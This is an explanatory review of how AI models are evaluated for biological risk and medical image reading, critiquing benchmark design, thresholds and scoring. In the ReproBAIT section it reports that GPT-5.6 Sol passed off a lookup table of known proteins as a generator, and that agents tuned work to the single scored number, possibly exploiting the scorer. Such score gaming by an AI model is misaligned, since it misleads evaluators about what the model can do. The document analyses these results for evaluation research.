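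Astra failed ProtocolQA, but four-fifths of the experts would have failed too, so the result does not show that Astra is worse at troubleshooting than a typical scientist. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to thresholds of this kind, arguing that companies are beginning to set the bar so high that actual virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might not count as concerning. Their objection is strong if the aim is to detect whether a model could give a novice useful help, since a novice might benefit from even an average adviser.

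### Figures, photographs and video

ProtocolQA is part of *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), a collection of 2,457 questions in eight categories meant to test whether models can carry out research tasks rather than recall facts. One of those tasks is reading figures from scientific papers, such as graphs and microscope images. This is a different skill from diagnosing a failed experiment, because researchers have already selected, cropped, labeled and captioned the images in a paper.

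*LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) appeared in February 2026 as a harder successor covering similar broad categories. It includes figures, tables, procedures, biological sequences, patents and clinical trials. According to the *LABBench2* entry in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, testers can choose how the model receives files and whether it has tools. A program with fixed rules grades some answers and a language model grades the rest. These settings and grading methods can all affect a score, particularly in figure reading, where a model with tools might enlarge a crowded graph before answering.

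Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard ranks models by their mean score across the sub-benchmarks, and lists only models that have completed at least 14 of the 15. The mean is a poor guide to visual skill because, if each sub-benchmark has equal weight, a model that improved by 15 points on one set of figure questions would gain only 1 point overall. To assess whether a model has become better at reading images, assessors should look at its scores on individual sub-benchmarks.

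Several tests from 2026 come closer to the conditions of a working laboratory. *LabOPBench* (2026) contains 756 questions that experts based on real laboratory materials from organic synthesis and materials science. It tests whether a model can decide what a scientist should do given the evidence at hand, rather than whether it can produce a plausible procedure. The eight multimodal models tested often misread the evidence or made decisions that did not suit the circumstances. A single score would not show whether a model needs better vision to read the images correctly or better judgment to choose a practical next step.

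*BioEVAL* (2026) includes a pilot set of 10 image questions for bioengineering, with gels, bacterial growth curves, DNA sequencing traces and pictures of mammalian cells. The variety is useful, but with so few questions, each one is worth 10 percentage points. At a score of 60%, the standard error would be more than 15 points. *BioEVAL* therefore treats the results as a preliminary look at the skill and does not use them to rank models.

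*LabRobFail* (2026) tests how well vision-language models monitor a robot for failures in an automated chemistry laboratory. The test has six steps: identify what the robot is trying to do, detect a failure, locate it in time, judge its severity, classify it, and suggest a correction. Four small open-weight models detected failures with 47% to 60% accuracy, which is not much better than chance if the question is yes-or-no and half the runs are failures. Their accuracy in locating the failure in time was far lower, at 6% to 14%. Qwen3-VL-8B was the best of the four at detection and the worst at timing, so the ability to detect a failure evidently does not imply the ability to identify when it happened.

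Those four models are much weaker than the ones that leading developers assess before release, so the figures do not show the limit of what AI can do. The breakdown is still a good way to examine laboratory video, because each step fails for different reasons. The weakest part is the scoring of corrections, which measures how many words and phrases a model's advice shares with a reference answer. This method can give a low score to sound advice that is worded differently, and a high score to advice that could ruin the experiment because it differs from the reference by a single "not".

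Models can also produce video, which might one day convey tacit knowledge. *LabInstruct* (2026) asked eight leading models to generate instructional videos of laboratory procedures. The scenes and objects usually looked right, but the videos often left out required actions, put them in the wrong order or made them hard to see. Videos of longer procedures were worse, mainly because they did not show the whole procedure. *LabInstruct* concludes that such videos are unreliable as a sole source of instruction. A novice would have particular trouble noticing a missing step, because the video would still look convincing.

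### Whether answering questions measures laboratory skill

One objection to all these tests is that answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. Cai (2025) makes part of this point in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, calling SecureBio's own test, the VCT, "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. In a laboratory, a useful adviser would ask what the cells looked like yesterday, propose a check, and revise its advice if the check came back negative.

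A VCT question also gives the model the relevant details, a suitable image and, in the multiple-choice version, a list of possible explanations. A novice using the model would have to notice that something was wrong, take a usable photograph and describe the procedure accurately, including the step they had unknowingly performed badly. They would then need the manual skill to follow the model's advice. A model could answer every VCT question correctly and still be of little use to someone who could not do these things.

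SecureBio partly agrees with a version of the objection, that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a person to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. If that is right, the test measures an ability that a determined novice needs in order to succeed. However, SecureBio assumes that the novice is stuck for lack of advice, and some failures come from clumsy technique, poor equipment or impatience.

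Virologists who average 22% on test questions in their own specialties still run successful experiments. In the laboratory they can repeat a step, ask a colleague or try two remedies side by side, and they do not need to identify every true statement on a list in one attempt. The test differs enough from laboratory work that a low score is weak evidence that a model would be useless, and a high score is weak evidence that it would let a novice succeed.

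Such tests still have practical advantages. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies. Readers can usually examine sample questions, whereas developers often describe their other evaluations too vaguely for anyone to interpret the results. Benchmarks are also quick enough to run on every new model. SecureBio had only a week with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which is enough time to ask hundreds of questions but far too little to train novices and grow cells.

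Some evidence connects a model's written advice to physical results. Cai says that SecureBio has tested some model-written procedures in a laboratory and found that they work, although the people carrying them out were presumably competent. In 2025, SecureBio also asked some of the virologists who had taken part in the VCT whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, yet none of them was using language models at work. Habits may have changed since, but this shows that a capability can exist for some time before it changes laboratory work.

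Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk, and made it a focus of the organization's work for 2026. The most direct way to answer it is to give novices a laboratory task and see whether those with a model do better than those without.

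## Tests of scientific design and prediction

Troubleshooting questions have answer keys because an expert has already solved the problem. They suit OpenAI's High level, which concerns known threats. The Critical level is partly about helping an expert create something new, and nobody can write an answer key for a discovery that hasn't been made. OpenAI lists creative ideation and the design of novel pathogens among the obstacles to that level, and tests the underlying skills through safer substitute tasks. In its current tests, the model must predict the result of an experiment that a laboratory has already run.

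The inputs are mostly text and tables, and seldom photographs. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a genome as a much longer string. A three-dimensional structure is a file of atomic coordinates, and experimental results are usually in a table. A language model can read all of these as text, but it could not analyze thousands of protein sequences well just by reading them, so OpenAI lets it write and run programs to analyze them. The scores therefore reflect skill in data analysis as well as biology. Because OpenAI has trained its models to refuse much of this work, it also tests a helpful-only version.

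### Four prediction tasks

Dyno Therapeutics developed the oldest of the four tasks, which concerns AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. AAV carries its DNA in a protein shell, and many altered shells package the DNA badly. The model receives 5,000 shell sequences with their measured packaging rates and has to predict the rates for 1,100 more. OpenAI compares the predicted ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the gap between a sequence's predicted and true ranks and *n* is the number of sequences. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

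Astra scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600 but above the 0.288 scored by a simple method based on ESM-2, an open protein model. With 1,100 sequences, the sampling error is only about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same, at 0.529.

The second task is to predict how mutations affect the function of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory measurements for drug discovery, measured the effects of 411 single-amino-acid changes. The model receives about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions by *R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)²/Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is a measured value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

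The third task uses academics' measurements of how well three previously uncharacterized bat coronaviruses could enter cells through the ACE2 receptors of 35 mammals. The academics used stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce and introduced no new mutations. The model has to predict and rank measurements that OpenAI withholds from it. Astra scored at most 0.45, little better than its predecessor's 0.43.

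The fourth test is about predicting evolution. Researchers let a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) evolve for 30 days alongside a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry) and sequenced both every day. At each time point, the model receives the data so far and rates how likely each candidate mutation is to appear next. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the published figures are averages per mutation, the threshold corresponds to giving each mutation that occurred a probability of about 1 in 12,000, and Astra's best result corresponds to about 1 in 290,000.

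| Task | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | Mean *R*² over three datasets | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

### The case for unpublished results

A model that can search the web, as it can on the AAV task, may find a published result that it did not memorize. OpenAI therefore built the three newer tasks on results that the experimenters had not released. A model can still draw on published work about related proteins and viruses, as a human expert would, but it can't recall or look up the answer. Because so much is already known about SHP2, OpenAI also excluded its best-studied mutations from the set to be predicted.

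This protection ends when the experimenters publish, which academics generally want to do. OpenAI plans to refresh the datasets.

Measurement noise also limits how well any model can score. If 30% of the variation in the SHP2 data were measurement error, even a model that predicted every variant's true value would score only about 0.70, not far above the 0.60 threshold. Measuring the same variants repeatedly would give an estimate of the highest score a model could reach.

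### Thresholds set by opinion

OpenAI based the thresholds for the three new tasks on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The survey's small size is not its main weakness. If the experts' suggestions for SHP2 had a standard deviation of 0.15, their average would have a standard error of 0.15/√14 = 0.04, and Astra's result of 0.40 would still be well below that average.

The larger problem is that the thresholds for the new tasks rest on experts' opinions about what score should cause concern. For the virology test, OpenAI took its threshold from the scores of virologists who answered the questions. Nobody has yet observed the point at which better prediction of SHP2 mutations starts to help with a dangerous design, and even a survey of 1,400 experts would not supply that evidence. OpenAI says these thresholds are preliminary and difficult to set, and it expects to change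 them.

The phage–plasmid threshold has somewhat better support, because OpenAI also consulted a statistical baseline, which bases its predictions on mutations that recurred in other lines of the experiment. The model apparently receives data only from the line it is predicting, so some of its shortfall may be due to missing data rather than a lack of skill.

OpenAI argues that the SHP2 task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited Critical-level ability. This is plausible for a model working alone, but an expert with a laboratory can use a much weaker predictor, since even a rough ranking reduces the number of variants to test. With a correlation of 0.53 and normally distributed data, the model's top-ranked tenth of candidates would average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. The benefit grows gradually with the correlation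 and doesn't jump at 0.600.

### Two tests that OpenAI retired

One of the retired tests is the protein-binding test whose software leaked that exactly one protein in each group of five would bind. OpenAI had otherwise designed it carefully. The proteins in each group were so similar, and AlphaFold 2 (a program that predicts protein structures) rated them all so highly, that simple shortcuts would not reveal which one bound in the laboratory.

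The leak made the right answer much easier to guess. Five proteins can form 31 non-empty sets, so a model that guesses a set at random has about a 3% chance of naming the right one. A model that uses the leak to guess only single proteins has a 20% chance, two-thirds of the 30% threshold, without any more knowledge of biology. Two checkpoints might therefore differ in score only because one of them used the leak.

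Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Picking one protein at random from every group would have scored about 20%. Astra's answers must have failed systematically, perhaps because it named several proteins or none, so the zero is poor evidence of its knowledge of binding.

The second retired test had a fault in its grading. The model had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes on and off. OpenAI scored the designs with BPNet, a family of neural networks that predict binding, without ever making the DNA. It then counted how often the designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11.27% of 550 comparisons, far short of the 90% threshold.

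A program that searches for sequences with the highest binding predicted by BPNet will find some that bind well and others whose binding BPNet overestimates. The harder it searches, the more of its apparent gain can come from BPNet's errors. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model was improving at biology or imitating those errors. Astra's low score is also less reassuring because Ledidi may have won some of its contests by exploiting the same errors.

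Assessors can test a model's molecular designs by making the molecules, as OpenAI did with its partner Onava for proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets, which included proteins involved in cancer and immune disease. More than half of the successes were for a single target. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed sequences for three new protein shapes, and 14 of 107 bound.

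These results are harder to dismiss than a high score from BPNet, but GPT-6.2 did not produce them alone. In the first experiment it designed only the shapes, while a specialized model supplied the sequences and others helped choose which candidates to make. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarizes coverage in *Nature*, reports that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that, for one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

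### Forecasting experiments and inventing methods

Scientists have to decide which ideas are worth testing as well as predict measurements. In April 2026, SecureBio gave a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched those of a real study that had not yet been published. This evidence is anecdotal, and reviewers who know what the scientists did may overestimate the resemblance.

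OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict experimental results. According to the company's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics supplied 21 private results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026. For each experiment, the model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

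A probability can be scored more finely than a yes-or-no prediction. One common method, the Brier score, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A set of 21 results is small under any scoring method. If each one supplied a single yes-or-no hypothesis, random guessing would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, and the sample is too small to support much stronger claims.

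EUREKA-Bench, also exploratory, tests whether a model can invent new computational methods for biology. The model develops a method for a prediction problem, such as estimating a protein's stability or matching phages to the bacteria they infect. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on withheld results and grades its novelty separately. A combined score would be misleading because it could rate an accurate textbook method the same as a new but useless one. Novelty is harder to grade than accuracy because someone has to decide how far a method departs from earlier work.

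OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas using a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. But the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialized knowledge, while the Critical level partly concerns help for people who already have that knowledge. Anthropic's exercises with teams of experts are closer to that case.

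The Critical level also covers a model that completes the whole engineering process unaided. Sequitur Research tested part of this in simulation, where GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without further guidance. OpenAI has no threshold for this test, but according to thezvi, it has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical level in biology, starting with four detailed scenarios.

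### Rebuilding biological AI tools

A model that predicts poorly on its own may still be able to build a specialized tool that predicts well. Some developers of biological AI tools withhold their code to prevent misuse, but this offers little protection if an AI agent can recreate the tool from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well agents can do this. Each agent received the training data, either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, and 12 hours with one graphics processor, but no internet access. The score, called reproduction fidelity, is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's.

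The tests covered one function of each of three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape, RFdiffusion3 generates new shapes, and the third, which the researchers do not name because it is commercial, designs small molecules. These are the average results over three attempts for the two simpler tools:

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Commercial tool, full paper |
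|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 100.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 99.9% |

The agents concentrated on the one number that determined their score, which the original developers had less reason to do, so a score above 100% does not mean that the agent built a better tool. An attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19 on average.

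Withholding the full paper lowered the ProteinMPNN scores by only 5 to 9 points. The agents may have remembered some of what the abstract left out, since ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked the transcripts for recalled details, looked for exact matches with the original code, and found moderate evidence of memorization. The commercial tool's code has never been public, and the agents matched its performance even when given only the abstract, but that tool was also the simplest of the three.

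RFdiffusion3 was much harder to match. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to equal it, with an average of 99.6%, but had submitted a lookup table of known proteins instead of building a generator. Between 86% and 98% of its "new" shapes were near-copies of structures in a public database. Claude Opus 5 reached 60.0% on its best attempt, but its shapes almost entirely lacked beta sheets, a basic structural element that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 samples. Shapes without beta sheets may be easier to get past the scoring program. The researchers had to examine the proteins to interpret both models' scores.

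Assessments of new models now include ReproBAIT. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 83% over six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had earlier reported an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing that figure with Astra's 83% would hide nearly all of the gain. SecureBio also reports that the helpful-only version of Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks.

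ReproBAIT supplies clean training data and a single number to improve, but most scientific work offers neither. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks that involved reproducing published findings in 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 findings. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they were weakest at validating the results.

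## Medical tests and whether the model uses the image

OpenAI tested health and vision separately in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The health scores come from written conversations. The vision tests combined images with disallowed requests and checked whether the model responded safely. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests, but neither set of results shows how well it reads a scan. Doctors and academics have built tests of that skill, though models can answer many medical image questions without the image.

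### Scoring health advice

HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test, consists of 5,000 simulated conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Good health advice can take many forms, so instead of a single correct answer, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation that lists what a response should or should not do and assigns points to each item. As *TheraAgent* (2026) explains, the score is the points a response earns divided by the maximum possible.

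Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour. Under a hypothetical rubric, a response might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for naming warning signs and 4 for plain language, and lose 5 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A plainly worded response that recommends an ambulance but names no warning signs earns 14 of the 20 points, or 70%. A response that names the warning signs in plain language but never mentions an ambulance still earns 50%.

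Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, so a developer could raise its score by training a model to write more. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. If *S* is the unadjusted score, *L* is the average length of a response in characters, and *k* is the penalty for each extra 500 characters, then:

Adjusted score = *S* − *k* × (*L* − 2,000) / 500

A model whose responses average 2,000 characters keeps its score, and one that writes less gains points. On HealthBench Professional, a version about clinicians' work, *k* is 1.47 points per 500 characters. Astra scored 68.2 before adjustment. Its responses averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over 2,000, so it lost 1.47 × 1,185/500 = 3.5 points and finished at 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were about as long, and its score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The adjustment therefore hardly affects the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra,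 which is 4.1 points before adjustment and 4.2 after.

The length adjustment matters more when models write at different lengths. On the original HealthBench, where *k* is 2.99, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 unadjusted with responses of 2,313 characters, while Astra scored 56.9 with responses of 1,760. After adjustment, the scores are 56.5 for GPT-5.5 and 58.3 for Astra. A decline of 1.5 points becomes a gain of 1.8, so the direction of progress depends on the choice of *k*. A fixed penalty also applies equally to padding and to an extra paragraph that a patient needed.

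OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, beyond which differences in score reflect flaws in the test more than differences in the models' advice. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the newest models, because gains on that test have better predicted gains on its private tests. The easiest version, HealthBench Consensus, can no longer show much progress, since GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored within 0.1 points of one another.

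Comparisons between companies need more care. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra (apparently from before the September correction), 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded them with its own GPT-5.4. This followed the test's intended procedure, but a grader may give higher scores to the style of answer that its developer trains models to give. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a request, OpenAI substituted the older Claude Opus 5, so the score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

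### Exam questions and difficult scans

In 2025, two tests of GPT-5 on medical images seemed to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found that it outperformed "pre-licensed medical experts" by 24% in reasoning on MedXpertQA, a set of hard exam-style questions that includes a section with images. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) cite that result, but on their own 50 cases, GPT-5 scored 30% and board-certified radiologists scored 83%.

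The format of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A typical exam question describes the patient and offers a list of possible answers. In RadLE, the model receives one image and must give the single most specific diagnosis, with no medical history or answer options. Two radiologists chose the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions, keeping only those in which the image alone established one clear diagnosis. Of the 50 cases, 24 were CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Experts scored the answers without knowing who had given them, awarding 1 point for the exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

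Datta and colleagues tested five models through the websites ordinary users visit, running each model three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. When they had GPT-5 reason at high effort, it took 66 seconds per case instead of 10, but accuracy rose only from 25% to 26%. This would be expected if the encoder had already lost the finding. But with 50 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

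GPT-5's written reasoning shows several kinds of mistake. In one case it missed a ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the tube from the kidney, and confidently described cysts in two normal kidneys. In another it correctly identified signs of overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray, then concluded that the X-ray was normal. Better image reading would help with the first mistake but not the second, where GPT-5 had already identified the abnormality.

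About three months after testing GPT-5, the same group tested a new Google model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis in which GPT-5 had wavered between two other bowel conditions. It found the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, noted signs of inflammation in the surrounding fat and ruled out similar conditions.

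The gain over GPT-5 is large, but the title's comparison with trainees is less secure. The original paper reports an overall score of 45% for the trainees, which can't be the average of their scores on CT (57%), MRI (58%) and X-rays (53%) because it is lower than all three. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores average 56%, which would put Gemini's 51% below the trainees and its 57% level with them. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives the published 30%, so the inconsistency seems to lie in the human scores. The radiologists' three scores also average 87%, not the published 83%. The study had only four trainees and four radiologists.

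Models' scores differ more on MedXpertQA than on some older tests. *ClinFusion* (2026) lists scores of 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 52.9% for GPT-5.2 and 42.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on what appear to be MedXpertQA's image questions. On SLAKE, an older set of questions about medical images, the same models scored between 72.6% and 80.3%. A developer could therefore report that its model was close to the best or far behind, depending on the test it chose.

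### Newer models on medical images

Ashoka University's CRASH Lab, which built RadLE, has since expanded it to 200 cases and tested 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. RadLE's cases are deliberately difficult, so a hospital can't use either version to estimate how often a model would misread an ordinary chest X-ray.

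Broader tests also suggest that models are weaker on images than on text. In *MedBench v5*, published in June 2026, the leading models had nearly the same scores on written clinical reasoning. On tasks with images, the best models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged only about 50 points. Some of those tasks involve comparing three-dimensional scans from different dates, as a radiologist does when checking whether a tumor has grown.

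In November, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a comparison of 78 models in *Sage-Med* (2026). Existing models trained specifically for medicine trailed general-purpose ones on 29 of 31 public image tests. Larger models did better mainly on text, and switching on a reasoning mode did not close the gap on images. Datta and colleagues found a similar result when GPT-5 reasoned for longer.

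The laboratory also introduced its own model, which averaged 57.7% on 13 unpublished test sets from 14 hospitals and other institutions, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51.2%. Unpublished tests are a good defense against contamination. However, the laboratory trained its model on more than 100 private datasets, and if these resemble the test images, its model had an advantage over OpenAI's.

General-purpose models also led in a small study of wound care. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026) showed six models photographs of 20 patients' wounds and asked 12 questions about each. ChatGPT answered 72.5% correctly, Claude 62.1%, and the best medical model, HuluMed, 40.0%. Models were better at describing what was visible, such as dead tissue, than at deciding what to do about it.

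The scoring accounts for part of the gap, because Xue and colleagues marked any hedged answer wrong. Claude often identified the right course of action but added conditions, so it got no credit. The effect may have been larger for the weakest model, Google's MedGemma 27B. At least five of the 12 questions were yes-or-no and two had three options. Guessing on those seven and getting the rest wrong would score 26% on average, but MedGemma 27B scored 17.5%. A model that does worse than guessing has usually failed to answer in the required form, and Xue and colleagues note that MedGemma often gave no direct answer.

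Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, describe a more specific weakness. They gave seven leading systems 32 real cases, each containing a feature known to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns, and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". Radiologists make the same mistake, which they call satisfaction of search. For example, someone who spots an obvious broken rib may miss the faint nodule beside it. The result deserves a larger test, both because 32 cases chosen to mislead cannot show how common the error is and because one author works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the 28 unpublished cases.

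### Removing the image

These tests measure how often a model answers correctly, but not whether it used the image. As with the VCT, the text alone may be enough to answer a question, since one about a brain scan may also mention the patient's age, symptoms and blood results. Testers can check this by image ablation, removing or altering the image to see whether the answer changes.

In the simplest version, testers give the model each question with its image and record whether the answer is right. They then ask the same question without the image, keeping the wording and settings the same. Finally, they compare the two answers to each question. The model can be right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, or wrong both times.

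Results from a Japanese board exam for radiologists show why this is worth doing. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models tested, at 72%. Without the images, o3 still scored 67%, so the images added only 5 points.

The net gain can also hide a lot. This table shows three hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions and score 72% with the images.

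| Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Right only with the image | 7 | 27 | 52 |
| Right only without the image | 2 | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong both times | 26 | 6 | 23 |
| **Score with images** | **72%** | **72%** | **72%** |
| **Score without images** | **67%** | **67%** | **25%** |

Model A answers mostly from the text and gains little from the images. Model B also gains only 5 points, but the images change many of its answers, making 27 wrong answers right and 22 right answers wrong. Its developer might improve it by finding out why it misreads so many images, whereas Model A's developer would first have to get the model to use them. Model C depends on the images for most of its score. It would be by far the best choice for a hospital that needs to read scans with little information about the patient, but the usual headline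 score would rank all three models equally.

Some answers change by chance from one run to the next. If Model B changed 40 answers when asked the same questions twice with the images in place, chance would explain most of the 49 changes in the table. Testers can estimate this background rate by repeating one of the conditions, though this adds to the cost.

### How much images matter in Japanese licensing exams

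*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large ablation study using Japan's national licensing examinations for 11 health professions. The test set contains 9,905 text-only questions and 2,579 questions with images. Averaged across the professions, GPT-5 scored 95.1% on the text-only questions and 78.8% on those with images, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.3% and 57.7%. The questions with images may simply be harder, so these gaps don't necessarily measure how poorly the models interpret images. Xun and colleagues therefore retested 20 models on the same questions with the images removed.

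The effect varied widely between professions. Removing the images lowered the six commercial models' average accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the exam for public health nurses. This implies a drop from about 88% to 82% on the physicians' questions and from about 72% to 32% on the nurses' questions.

A likely reason is that many questions for physicians begin with a detailed case history, which often points to the diagnosis, while a question for a public health nurse may ask about numbers that appear only in a chart or table. The nurses' result is less precise because their exam appears to have had only 36 questions with images (every model's score on it is a multiple of 1/36).

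Earlier collections of licensing questions with images concentrated on physicians, and in Japan the physicians' questions depended least on the images. A developer's reported score of 90% on these questions could therefore mostly reflect the model's medical knowledge rather than its use of the images.

The medical models that Xun and colleagues tested made little observable use of the images, and they still gave many of their correct answers when the images were removed. They were also much less accurate, with Hulu-Med 32B averaging 36.8% on the image questions compared with 79.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a model on medical images evidently does not ensure that it will rely on them.

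### What image ablation can't show

If a model answers a question correctly even when the image is removed, the image was unnecessary for that question, but the model may still have used it when it was available. Similarly, when a patient's history and X-ray both point to pneumonia, a careful doctor would consult both but could reach the diagnosis from either.

Japan's health ministry publishes the licensing exams with their answers, so a model that answers a question correctly without the image may be relying on the case history or on memory of the published answer. RadLE's unpublished cases would avoid this contamination.

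Removing an image can also make its contribution look larger than it was, because the usual scoring marks a model wrong even when it sensibly declines to answer without the scan. Testers can instead substitute a scan from another patient or erase part of the original. Xun and colleagues mention an earlier test, DrVDBench, that erases an organ or a diseased area to see whether the model responds to the change. If a model still describes a tumor after testers have erased it, the description must be based on something other than the tumor's appearance in the scan.

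Cases in which the text and image disagree may be the most revealing. For example, a patient's history might strongly suggest pneumonia when the X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Relying on the text would be dangerous here, even though it would give the right answer in most other cases. The Shanghai laboratory cites earlier research in which accuracy depended on how informative the text was, but not on how informative the image was. Doctors often order scans to look for something unexpected, and a model that relied on the text would fail in those cases while doing well on ordinary questions.

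Testers can also keep the image and change the words. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) tests whether models can choose the right caption for a medical image from two options. Each wrong caption is the right one with one medical term replaced by another from the same category. For example, "Plain x-ray of the chest" became "Arteriography of the chest", meaning an image of the arteries. The 65,464 tests cover 15 categories, including diseases, body parts and medical devices.

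Guessing would score 50%. All four medical models that Limanond and colleagues tested were less accurate than the researchers expected, despite strong results on other medical tests. These are small research models, much weaker than Astra, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that large developers now release. But it shows that a model can score well on one set of medical image questions and still fail an apparently easier task.

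A high score on *Medical-Checklist* would be harder to interpret than a low one. Because Limanond and colleagues chose the replacement terms at random, most of the wrong captions make no medical sense, and a model with enough medical knowledge could reject many of them without seeing the image. Testing the model on the captions alone would show how many. Captions that differ only in "left" and "right" would be a better test of vision, since both versions are usually plausible. SecureBio's VCT-v2, the virology test revised to resist shortcuts, addresses a related problem.

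### Severity, confidence and differences between patients

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X*, which describes a model for radiology, points out that a finding may be trivial in one context and vital in another. Two models could each misread 5 scans in 100, but one that missed five collapsed lungs would be more dangerous than one that missed five harmless cysts.

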